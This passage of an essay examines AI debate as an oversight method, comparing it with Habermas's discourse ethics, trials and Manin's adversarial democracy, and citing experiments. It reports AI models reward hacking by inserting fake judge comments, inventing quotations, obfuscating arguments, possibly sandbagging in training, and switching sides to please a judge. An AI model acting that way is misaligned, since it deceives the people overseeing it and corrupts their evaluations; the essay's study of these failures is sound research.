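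The best reply is that the debaters' motives don't matter if honest argument is the best way to win. A should concede a good point whenever denying it would look worse. For example, if conceding would lower p to 0.4 but a feeble denial would lower it to 0.3, A does better by conceding. Irving and colleagues hope that training leads to an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its play, and that both debaters then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

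Some evidence supports this hope. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, and sometimes gave itself away by mentioning the instruction. Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because this was the easier way to win. The same happened without a critic, however, so the change can't be attributed entirely to debate.

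The reply is convincing for mathematics, where a judge can often recognise a mistake once somebody points it out. It is weaker in the case of the bed, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge. If she already believes that the young come first, A can win with a poor argument. Kenton and colleagues themselves warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell good reasoning from arguments that only seem plausible.

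### Turns, questions and new claims

Equal turns are the easiest of Habermas's conditions to meet. Both debaters have the same abilities and the same length limit, and they alternate. Speaking second can still be an advantage, because the second speaker can respond to the first. In the digit experiment, the honest program beat the liar in 90.4% of the six-pixel games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could speak simultaneously, or debate each question twice with the order reversed.

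The right to question is harder to secure. Each debater may attack anything the other has said, but the 2018 rules don't force the other to answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 and reported in *Writeup* that whoever defended the wrong answer could often dodge questions. In a debate about melting ice, one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied. The other pretended not to understand and asked a new question to change the subject. This breaks Habermas's rule that people must justify what they assert or explain why they won't. Under the 2018 protocol, it hurts the debater's chances of winning only if the judge notices.

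Barnes and colleagues therefore designed a stricter format. Both debaters present two to four claims at the same time and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of its argument, or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Debaters can now make small concessions as an ordinary move, though there is still only one winner.

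Ambiguity was a further problem. For example, A might say that the younger patient would "benefit more". If B shows that both patients have the same chance of survival, A can reply that it meant years of life. Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination, in which B can question a copy of A from just after it made the statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer. If it says "chance of survival", B can quote this to the judge.

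Cross-examination makes the right to question much more effective. It lets B question A as A was earlier in the debate, which is impossible in a conversation between people. But B uses it to expose A in front of the judge, not to find out whether A has a point. B may even ask the same question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer.

The protocol limits the right to introduce assertions in a different way. Debaters may make any claim in support of their answer, but they can't easily change the answer. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii should lose, and so should A if it first backs the younger patient and then suggests drawing lots. The digit experiment shows why, since lying was much easier for a program that didn't have to commit to an answer. In a discourse about the bed, though, somebody may well think of the best rule only halfway through.

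Limits on length restrict the debaters too. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, which had no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. They capped its comments at 150 words or fewer, which kept the contest balanced, but they admit that the cap can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

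### Letting the debaters choose their side

In the 2018 proposal, both debaters choose what to argue for, and Irving and colleagues stress that neither debater has to lie. Many later experiments assigned the sides instead, so one debater always had to defend a false answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a compromise called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it.

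They compared open debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant also chooses its own answer. In open consultancy, the judge believed the model about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, and slightly worse at accepting its correct answers. In the bed example, open debate would let one model defend a lottery because it preferred a lottery. Its opponent would have to attack the lottery whatever it preferred, so open debate would remove the sincerity problem for at most one of the two models.

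In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree with it. Both can win or both can lose, so the game is no longer zero-sum. If the proposer suggests a lottery, the critic can agree without giving anything up.

This removes the conflict built into the 2018 payoffs, but it has two weaknesses as a model of discourse. Neither model may change its position once the debate has begun, so any agreement between them has to exist before they argue. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train the models on these outcomes, so their study can't show whether the two would learn to collude, as Irving and colleagues feared.

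### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater who is free to question any claim may still not know which one to question. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that people defending a wrong answer could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is not prime. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above X, and so has no factors at all. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but can't tell which. Splitting the range again doesn't help, because at every stage the honest debater has to guess.

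Barnes and Christiano built such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They choose a claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and repeat this many times. Some of the claims will be false, and with enough false claims a debater can defend almost anything. Long honest arguments look much the same to a judge, since a single bad step can make them fail too.

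In the hospital, A might present a 200-step forecast concluding that the younger patient would gain 60 years. B knows from past cases that this can't be right but doesn't know which step is wrong. B has the right to question every step but has time to examine perhaps five.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the roles to deal with this. A "prover" breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and an "estimator" only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, marks the probability as too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. In the last round, human judgment settles a small claim. If the prover chose the right direction, its reward grows with the size of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

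If one of the 200 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each step a 99.5% probability of being correct and still say that the argument as a whole fails. The prover can't point to any one probability that is badly wrong, so it now gets almost no reward for an obfuscated argument.

This gain in reliability comes with a loss of equal rights. The estimator can't introduce claims, ask questions or choose what to discuss next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend such asymmetry for future protocols, but Habermas's rules forbid it. The judge in their theory is also an oracle, whose yes-or-no answers count as correct. If the disputed claim is that more years of life give a patient a stronger right to the bed, the estimator does well by predicting the judge's answer, and its score doesn't depend on what the patients could accept.

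The method only works well for stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the supporting claims. An honest prover that can't find a stable argument may lose even though its answer is true. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which invalidated its main theorem, and some of the researchers later found and repaired the mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* returns some initiative to the second debater, who can either choose a claim to contest or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the published papers support some conclusion, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it cites as support don't support the conclusion. If the second debater checks ten of them at random, it has about a 94% chance of catching the lie. If the first debater claims only 50 papers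 out of 99, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and the second debater can win by pointing this out.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This is the strongest theoretical support so far for the reply that honest argument wins. Its designers also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on these problems. In all these versions of AI debate, the judge's verdict is final and neither debater can ask her to defend it, whereas in a discourse anyone could question her opinion like any other assertion.

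### Accuracy on factual tasks

Early experiments with language models mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters argued about a text, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate beat consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

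Later results are more encouraging, though uneven. Elasky and colleagues asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

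Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. This explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five pairings. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from a single independent objection, and removing the rebuttals that followed had no measurable effect.

The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 is closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), for example by inserting comments that looked as if they came from the judge. Its true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training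 without a critic and training with the answer key.

Two percentage points is a small difference, but the stability is valuable because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The right of reply also mattered in this experiment after the researchers weakened the judge. The critic then often invented quotations, and judgments improved when the solver could respond.

The quality of the judge makes a large difference elsewhere too. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges and raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop may be due to chance.

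### What a developer would still have to show

Buhl and colleagues worked out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. They did this as a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns the AI researcher in the sealed data centre, which might sabotage its work, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

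1. Training has made the system nearly as good at the debate game as it can be.
2. A system that plays this well gives honest answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. It stays honest in use, because the training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Each claim needs further support. A model might deliberately avoid good arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The claims also depend on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and on human judgments that reliably reward correct answers. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind today.

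Honest answers would not settle everything either, because a debater can support a correct verdict and still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*).

The decision about the bed would be a poor fit for this safety case even if the safety case did not exclude value judgements. The safety case requires a setting in which a few errors do little damage, but here a single error could kill a patient. Buhl and colleagues also chose research questions partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias about them, whereas a judge deciding between a patient of 30 and a patient of 70 may be biased by her own age.

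## Courtrooms and public debates: adversaries before someone who decides

The human practices closest to AI debate are trials, where advocates try to win before judges who may be biased, and democratic debates, where citizens listen to rival speakers and then vote. Legal systems and democracies have dealt with these conditions for far longer than AI developers have. Theorists have argued for decades about whether either practice is cooperative in any sense Habermas would recognise.

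### Argument as a competition

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's £900 deposit because of a stained carpet, and the tenant says the stain was there when she moved in. If they try to settle this by argument, one has to make a claim and the other has to attack it. Habermas built these roles into his theory. Feteris (2003) explains in *The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory* that Habermas pictured argument as a process in which a proponent tries to convince an opponent, and described its procedure as a "search for truth organized in the form of a competition".

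In Habermas's account of argumentation, proponent and opponent set aside the pressure to act and treat the disputed claim as a hypothesis, so the landlord would have to consider the age of the stain as if £900 didn't depend on it. Habermas later wrote of a "cooperative competition for the better argument", a phrase quoted in *Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power* (Goodnight, 2003). The participants share the goal of agreement from the start, and they can also argue about what counts as a good argument. If the landlord accepts only photographs as evidence, the tenant can ask why her sister's memory of the carpet doesn't count.

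In the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas looked at argument as a process, a procedure and a product. According to Goodnight, the process involves speakers who intend to convince a "universal audience", the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's term for everyone able to follow the argument. The procedure is meant to end the dispute with an agreement based on reasons. The product is a set of arguments that support the claim.

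An AI debate produces arguments, but it ends with a verdict, and its audience is one particular judge. The audience matters because some arguments persuade only some people. If the landlord's lawyer knows that the judge rents out a flat herself, he might remark that everyone knows what tenants are like. The remark may help him with her, but it would fail with an audience that included tenants.

### Is a trial a discourse?

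Habermas at first treated a trial as strategic action, in a 1971 published exchange with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, according to *Habermas' Theory of Communicative Rationality* (Feteris, 1999). That view is understandable, because in court the tenant wants her £900, the landlord wants to keep it, and neither needs the other's agreement. If the landlord's lawyer privately concludes that the stain is old, he doesn't tell the court.

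Robert Alexy, whose rules of discourse Habermas later borrowed, disagreed. His special case thesis holds that legal argument is a special case of general practical discourse. Lawyers and judges argue about what somebody should do and claim that their answers are correct, as people in any practical discourse do. Legal argument is a special case because statutes, precedents and procedure restrict the reasons they may use.

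Alexy answers the objection that the parties only want to win by saying that they still have to argue as if they wanted the correct decision. The landlord's lawyer can't tell the court that his client should keep the deposit because his client would like the money. He has to say that the tenant caused the damage and that the lease makes her liable for it. Anyone can examine these reasons, and the tenant's lawyer can refute them.

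The claim to correctness is even clearer for a judge. A judge who announced, "The tenant must pay, and this ruling is legally mistaken," would contradict herself much like a speaker who says it is raining but he doesn't believe it. In *The Special Case Thesis and the Dual Nature of Law*, Alexy (2018) still defended the thesis with this claim, alongside the idea that law has a dual nature: it consists of enacted rules and also aims to be right.

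By 1981 Habermas had accepted the criticism, and in *The Theory of Communicative Action* he treated a trial as a form of communicative action. This seems to concede too much. If a lawyer has to offer reasons that claim to be correct, other people can hold those reasons to the standards of discourse, but it doesn't follow that the lawyer wants to reach an understanding with anyone. He is trying to influence the judge so that his client wins, which is strategic action by Habermas's own definition. It would be more accurate to say that the parties act strategically within a procedure that forces them to use arguments.

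Habermas's main book on law, *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), comes closer to this description. In Feteris's (2003) summary, codes of procedure set the limits within which the parties may deal with the law strategically. For example, the tenant's lawyer may choose which witnesses to call but may not bribe them.

In the same book Habermas rejected Alexy's special case thesis, though he did not return to his view of 1971. He still regarded legal argument as rational discourse under principle (D), but he denied that it is a part of moral discourse. A court's decision also has to fit the existing law and the values of a particular political community, so a good moral reason may not be enough. If the tenant sues a week after the legal deadline, the court may be right to turn her away even if she deserves the money.

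Some of this disagreement may be verbal, since Alexy wrote of general practical discourse, a broader category than moral discourse, but some of it is substantive. Alexy held that the rules of discourse often leave more than one answer open, and that a legal decision is only as rational as the legislation behind it. Habermas objected that this calls the rightness of legal decisions into question altogether. But he also made the legitimacy of laws depend on the democratic process that produced them, so it is hard to see how he could defend a ruling that applies a badly made law. Alexy seems to be right, and his point also applies to AI debate, where a judge who faithfully applies a bad criterion will give bad verdicts however well the debaters argue.

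### How court procedure makes up for motives

In his 1983 account, as Feteris reports, Habermas said that participants in an argument have motives besides finding the truth, and that they need institutions to keep those motives from deciding the outcome. He therefore distinguished the rules of discourse from the conventions that help people come close to following them in practice. A five-minute limit on each speech is one such convention, since it stops the landlord from talking until the tenant has to leave for work.

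Moral discussion also has weaknesses that good motives would not cure. It doesn't guarantee a correct result, a clear one, or one that arrives in time. Landlord and tenant could argue honestly about the stain for years. A court has to reach a decision, and Habermas lists four ways in which it restricts discussion in order to do so:

1. The arguments have to rest on the law in force.
2. The law limits the subjects the parties may raise and determines who has to prove what. A dispute about a deposit can't become a discussion of whether anyone should own flats to let.
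3. Each participant has a fixed role, and not everyone may join in.
4. There are deadlines.

Several of these restrictions conflict with the rules of discourse, which let everyone take part and introduce any assertion. Habermas accepts the restrictions because a community needs binding decisions, but he also expects the procedure to remain impartial. He thinks impartiality in a courtroom depends on a neutral judge, a hearing for both sides, rules on the burden of proof, and the judge's duty to justify her decision.

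It is therefore fairer to judge AI debate's turn limits and fixed roles by whether each serves a purpose, and whether something else makes up for what it removes, than to reject AI debate merely because they depart from the rules of discourse. The burden of proof is a good example. Suppose nobody can establish how old the stain is. If the landlord has to prove the damage, the tenant gets her money back, because somebody decided in advance that wrongly keeping a deposit is worse than wrongly returning one. An undecided judge in an AI debate may report a probability of 50%, and the 2018 protocol has no rule about which mistake would be worse.

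The duty to justify decisions is also weaker than it looks because, as Feteris points out, it doesn't tell a judge which reasons would make a decision rational. Habermas admitted that judges often justify their rulings poorly, but he thought the way people criticise those rulings reveals an ideal of impartiality central to law. That is plausible, though people can criticise a ruling properly only if the judge has stated her reasons.

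### Orators and their audience

The judge in a trial is an outsider, but the French political theorist Bernard Manin wanted citizens to hear adversaries when deciding their own affairs too. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017), he admits that the case for this isn't obvious. A trial starts with two opposed sides, whereas political proposals often overlap. A duty to be impartial also can't explain why citizens should hear both sides, because the decision affects them.

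He found his model in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, where opposing orators in the Athenian assembly try to persuade the citizens who will vote, not each other. In 427 BC the Athenians voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted. The next day they heard Cleon defend the decision and Diodotus attack it, and narrowly reversed it.

After the war, the Athenians made opposed speeches compulsory for some decisions. When somebody proposed to replace a law, he had to defend the new one before a large board of citizens drawn by lot, and five elected citizens had to defend the old one. The city assigned these five their side, just as many AI debaters are assigned theirs. Anyone could also challenge an assembly decision in court, where the challenger and the decision's proposer argued before ordinary citizens.

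Such debates have a mixed record. Thucydides also describes how, in 415 BC, Nicias argued against invading Sicily and Alcibiades argued for it. The assembly voted to invade, and Athens lost nearly the whole force. An opposing speech gives listeners a chance to notice a mistake, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

Manin still mainly argues that opposition improves decisions. Freedom to criticise isn't enough, because people want others to like them and often keep their doubts to themselves. Diversity isn't enough either. Manin imagines an assembly of very different people who all fear the same danger, discussing whether to give the police more powers. Each may find a new reason in favour while nobody looks for the drawbacks. John Stuart Mill praised the Catholic Church for letting a "devil's advocate" speak against making someone a saint. Manin replies that Mill overlooked the important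 fact that the Church required a devil's advocate.

He also draws on psychology, citing an experiment in which researchers gave the same documents about the death penalty to supporters and opponents of it, and each group came away more convinced of what it already believed. Members of a group also mostly discuss what all of them already know and neglect what only one of them knows. AI debate could help with this neglect, because training rewards a debater for mentioning what its opponent has left out.

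However, the death penalty experiment poses a problem for Manin. Both groups saw evidence that the other side found convincing, and they read it as support for their own view. Manin concludes that organisers have to make opposing arguments hard to overlook. He may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that listening to an opponent would have worked better than reading the documents.

In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore argue that people reason badly alone because the main use of reasoning is to exchange arguments with others. People tend to miss the faults in their own arguments and are better at finding faults in other people's. Only about one person in ten solves a well-known logic puzzle about turning over cards alone, but groups that discuss it do much better. If everyone looks for arguments for their own side and checks the other side's, their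 bias becomes a useful way to divide the work.

AI debate divides the labour similarly, with the debaters producing arguments and the judge checking them. But the people who solve the puzzle together convince each other, and those who were wrong can change their minds without losing anything. The evidence therefore supports discussion among people open to persuasion more directly than it supports a contest before a judge.

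### What the audience gets out of it

Manin's other reasons concern the public more than the decision. Like-minded people increasingly live near each other, watch the same channels and read the same websites, so many never encounter the views they reject. An adversarial debate presents opposing views in one place. It also makes choices easier to understand. Economic policy after a crisis may involve dozens of connected measures, but voters can follow a debate over whether to cut the deficit now or wait for growth to return.

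A two-sided debate can leave out other options. If a town debates whether to close its high street to cars, with one speaker for and one against, nobody may mention closing it only on Saturdays. The 1983 version of Habermas's principle (U) requires people to compare a norm with the known alternatives, so a debate that omits one fails the test, however well both speakers argue. Manin suggests taking each proposal in turn and hearing the case for and against it. Developers of AI debate could do the same, although somebody would still have to draw up the list of proposals.

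Even choosing an opposing view can cause trouble. Until 1987, the US fairness doctrine required radio and television stations to present opposing viewpoints on controversial public issues. Manin reports that stations responded by avoiding controversial subjects, and that people kept going to court over what counted as an opposing view. In AI debate, whoever sets the question chooses the opposing view.

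Manin's last reason is respect for the people who lose the vote. After a proper debate, they have at least heard the reasons for the decision they must obey, and the majority has had to listen to theirs. He compares this with parents, who owe their children reasons for their orders once the children are old enough to be autonomous. Niesen (2025), in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, notes that Manin agrees with followers of Habermas here. An AI debate gives people this respect only if they hear the arguments, but under the 2018 protocol a user may receive only the answer.

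But Niesen finds Manin's conception incompatible with Habermas's cognitivism, the view that questions about norms have rational answers. Manin doesn't expect speakers to convince each other, or assume that listeners will recognise the best solution when they hear it. In his view, public debate helps listeners convince themselves, and a vote settles any remaining disagreement. Manin's *Deliberación*, an essay on how to put deliberation into practice, therefore recommends focusing more on debate than on discussion.

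AI debate takes its form from this tradition, since its debaters speak to the judge and ignore each other's opinions. Its designers are closer to Habermas in their hopes, because they expect the better argument to lead the judge to the right answer.

### Who does well in a contest

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that contests of argument favour people who are already privileged. People who like contests and know the rules tend to win them. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), she objected that theorists of deliberation treat one style of speaking as the norm. This assertive, orderly and unemotional style comes more easily to educated, self-confident people.

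At the hearing about the high street, a lawyer for the shopkeepers might present five numbered points. A woman who cares for her elderly mother might say that her mother can't walk from the car park, and then start to cry. The chairman may thank her and move on, as if she had not made an argument. But she has told everyone how the rule would affect her mother, and under (U) they must consider such effects.

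Habermas's rules protect her in principle, since they allow people to express their attitudes, desires and needs. But a discussion that is formally open to everyone can still draw only a narrow group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his early work on the public sphere, meaning the coffee houses, salons and journals in which people began to criticise governments in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In theory, any literate person could join in and participants treated differences in status as a private matter, but nearly all of them were educated men who owned property.

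Young wanted democratic communication to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument. Niesen reports that Manin refused to broaden deliberation in this way and excluded displays of emotion from it. Manin would give the platform mainly to experts, activists, representatives of associations and people of recognised moral authority, and let a live audience question them. An association of carers could then put the woman's case, probably better than she did, but the town would hear from the woman herself only if she asked a question.

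Cooperative formats have similar problems. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that deliberation weakens the competition between political programmes on which democracy depends. He adds that people with strong preferences and plenty of money can easily take over institutions intended for deliberation and use them to bargain for what they want. A property company can send somebody to every meeting of a round table, while the carer can't leave her mother alone for an evening. Young and Shapiro may both be right, since people can gain an advantage through confidence in a contest or persistence at a round table.

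AI debate avoids one of these inequalities. If the debaters are copies of the same model, neither is held back by shyness or inexperience, whereas in court the landlord may have the better lawyer. But the debaters can mention the mother and the car park only if they have that information, and they will keep doing so only if it helps them win. If judges prefer statistics to stories, training will teach both debaters to leave such stories out.

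### The players' motives and the aim of the procedure

A practice can have a purpose that none of its participants share. Toscano's *Ethics for Adversaries and Political Deliberation* discusses institutions that deliberately promote conflict between participants, with examples from law, markets, politics and sport. Two bakers who compete for customers may care only about profit, but the town gets cheaper bread. If courts and AI debates work like this, it doesn't matter that the advocates only want to win.

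The comparison is fairly good when the goal is a correct verdict. The tenant's lawyer may care only about his fee and still find the photograph that shows the stain was there on the day she moved in, and his motive doesn't make the photograph any less informative.

Bread can be cheap whatever the bakers believe, but mutual understanding consists partly in what the participants think, so a procedure can't produce it without their being aware of it. If a landlord and tenant leave court each convinced that the other is a liar, they have a verdict, perhaps the right one, but no mutual understanding.

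Adversarial debate may still produce understanding among the people listening. In Manin's assembly, citizens come to understand a choice better by listening to orators who don't listen to each other. In court, the judge, unlike the lawyers, tries to work out what happened and then has to explain her decision to the parties. The tenant may lose, read the judgment and see that the deadline had passed. The lawyers' competition has then helped the tenant and the judge understand the case in the same way, even though the lawyers never sought an understanding with each other.

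This defence works for courts and assemblies because someone in them is trying to understand, and because the people affected can find out which reasons were decisive. AI debate also has a judge who tries to understand, but the 2018 protocol doesn't require her to explain her verdict to the people it affects.

Manin also saw that some motives do more damage than others. Under his principle of relevant reasons, speakers should defend or attack a proposal only on its merits. They may promote their own interests if they declare them and those interests are relevant to the subject. A shopkeeper who fears losing customers may speak against closing the high street. A politician who opposes the closure to advance his career brings in an interest unrelated to cars or shops, so Manin wanted to keep such debates away from elections.

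An AI debater is rewarded for winning, whatever the subject, so its stake in a debate is more like a politician's stake in a career than a shopkeeper's stake in a trade. By this standard, AI debaters are the kind of speaker Manin hoped to keep out of his civic debates.

He was not always this strict, however. He also supported televised debates between party leaders, even though they have careers to protect, because a leader who has to face an opponent is better than one who speaks unchallenged. The same argument supports AI debate as an alternative to trusting a single model, but it doesn't make the contest a discourse.

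### What courts have that AI debate may lack

A landlord and tenant can look up the law before they go to court, but the judge in an AI debate may have only a one-line instruction. That may be enough for a question of fact, but in the case of the intensive-care bed, she would have to invent the rule and apply it in the same decision.

Habermas separates justifying a norm from applying it. In discourses of justification, which in a democracy belong to the legislature, people ask whether a norm is valid. In discourses of application, which belong to the courts, they ask how a norm they already accept bears on a particular case. If a hospital had a published rule that a bed goes to the patient more likely to survive, two AI debaters could argue about which patient that is, much as lawyers would. Without a rule, one judge would have to decide both what the rule should be, which is a legislature's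 job, and how it applies to these patients. Adversarial debate before a judge therefore seems much better suited to applying a norm than to justifying one.

Courts also usually give reasons for important decisions, and people outside the case can respond to them. A journalist can attack a judgment, and voters can demand a new housing law because of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas counted courts, like parliaments, as a formal part of the public sphere and thought their legitimacy depended on the right exchange with the unregulated discussion outside. The judge in the 2018 protocol gives no reasons, so outsiders have very little to criticise.

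A tenant who thinks the judge made a mistake can often appeal. AI debate has no appeals process, and a mistaken verdict can do lasting harm because training reinforces the winning argument. Developers could have a second judge review a sample of verdicts and let the debaters attack the first judge's reasons. This would catch careless mistakes, but not a bias that both judges share.

The parties' stake in the outcome is the hardest thing to copy. The tenant needs her £900, so she remembers that she emailed a photograph of the carpet to the landlord's agent on her first evening. If the landlord offers her £600, she can accept and end the case. That would be a bargain and not an agreement in Habermas's sense, but she gets to decide whether it is good enough.

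Two AI debaters arguing over a woman's deposit don't need the money and can't accept an offer on her behalf. Their judge, like a judge in court, has no stake in the case either, so there may be nobody in the debate who has to live with the result. This hardly matters when the question is whether a program contains a bug. But when the question is which patient gets a hospital bed, the debate leaves out the people affected, whose agreement Habermas requires. Developers can publish criteria, ask for reasons and allow appeals without changing who takes part, but they have to include those people if the participants are to have a real stake in the result.

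## Models debating moral dilemmas: is a debater sincere?

Habermas's sincerity rule requires debaters to mean what they say, and two AI debaters could do so even with nothing at stake in an argument about somebody else's deposit or hospital bed. Questions with an answer key are a poor test of sincerity, because researchers tend to treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that lying requires believing that the claim is false. A debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer could defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, so the supposed difficulty of lying would not help the judge.

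They therefore had models debate moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, after first trying to establish what each model believed.

### Measuring what a model believes

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. One was whether a high-school teacher should ignore a student cheating in an exam when the student has had a hard time and needs to pass to move up a class. Most described scenarios like this, but 50 were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

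OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, in at most 50 words, with instructions not to give neutral answers. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

The models answered these questions very consistently. On a scale from 0, for no variation between repeated answers, to about 1.1, the four models averaged between 0.01 and 0.02. They also followed recognisable priorities. For example, whenever keeping a promise meant breaking the law, they chose the law.

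A stable answer is only weak evidence of a belief, as Carro and colleagues admit. A model that is not allowed to stay neutral has to pick an answer, and it may pick the same one every time without being committed to it. Some philosophers also treat accuracy as a sign of belief in a language model, but nobody can check whether an answer about the teacher is accurate. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports simulated debates on 131 moral dilemmas about relationships. Giving the AI agents different personas changed their initial moral stances, and political ideology and personality had the largest effects. The beliefs that Carro and colleagues measured may therefore belong to the character a model plays by default.

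Discarding more than half of the questions probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas, where a small change of wording changed a model's answer. The results therefore cover only questions that each of the four models answered consistently.

### Free to choose a side

Before each consultancy and each debate in which the models spoke in turn, the researchers let one model choose its side. They told the model that the goal was to convince the judge, and they described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's measured belief. One model, for example, had put doing one's duty above retribution, so they described its judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

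When given a description of the judge, the models often switched to the side that judge would favour. They rarely switched when asked the same question without the description. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, and the other two when they didn't.

In a human discussion, this would clearly be insincere. Suppose a colleague tells you that the teacher must report the cheating, then argues the opposite that afternoon to a headmaster known for his leniency. You would conclude that she didn't mean what she told one of you. Habermas thought that people judge sincerity this way, by comparing words with conduct.

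One defense of the debaters is that their prompts made winning the primary objective and forbade them to concede or abandon their side. Researchers suspend the sincerity rule, much as a court does for advocates, when they assign the sides and the judge knows it. Letting the debaters choose their sides did not restore the rule here, and it may even be worse than assigning them, because a judge who hears that a debater chose its own side will naturally take the choice as a sign of belief.

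This objection doesn't apply to every protocol that lets a debater choose its side. In their 2024 open debates, Kenton and colleagues asked the model for its answer without mentioning that it would have to persuade anybody. Hiding the judge's outlook from the debaters would remove the incentive to choose the side the judge favors in a single debate. It would work less well in training, where a model can learn the judge's preferences from which arguments win.

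The described judges were also imaginary. The actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was given no personality and was told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that models tried to please a judge, but not that this would have worked.

### Does believing a claim make it easier to defend?

In simultaneous debates, both models wrote their arguments at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. Each model had three turns of about 200 words. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate twice with the order of the arguments reversed. This produced 24 verdicts per question, or 3,480 in all.

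The researchers summarised the results with Elo ratings, best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). The most persuasive model was o3, at +110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at +12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3. The formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and o3 actually won 80% of the time.

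Carro and colleagues then rated each model twice, once for debates in which it defended its measured belief and once for those in which it argued against it. All four models did better when defending what they believed. The same was true in consultancy, whether or not the model had chosen its side. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the original hope for AI debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

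The judge's record suggests another explanation. For each question, the researchers counted how often the judge picked its more frequent choice. A judge that tossed a coin would also favour one side slightly by luck, so the last column of the table shows the average expected from coin tosses.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the more frequent side | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
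| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The judge mostly picked the same side no matter which model defended it. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. That is plausible, but on some questions one side may have had the better argument. One question is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and any sensible debate judge would give the same answer all 24 times. The experiment can't separate these causes because nobody asked the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its opinion before the debates.

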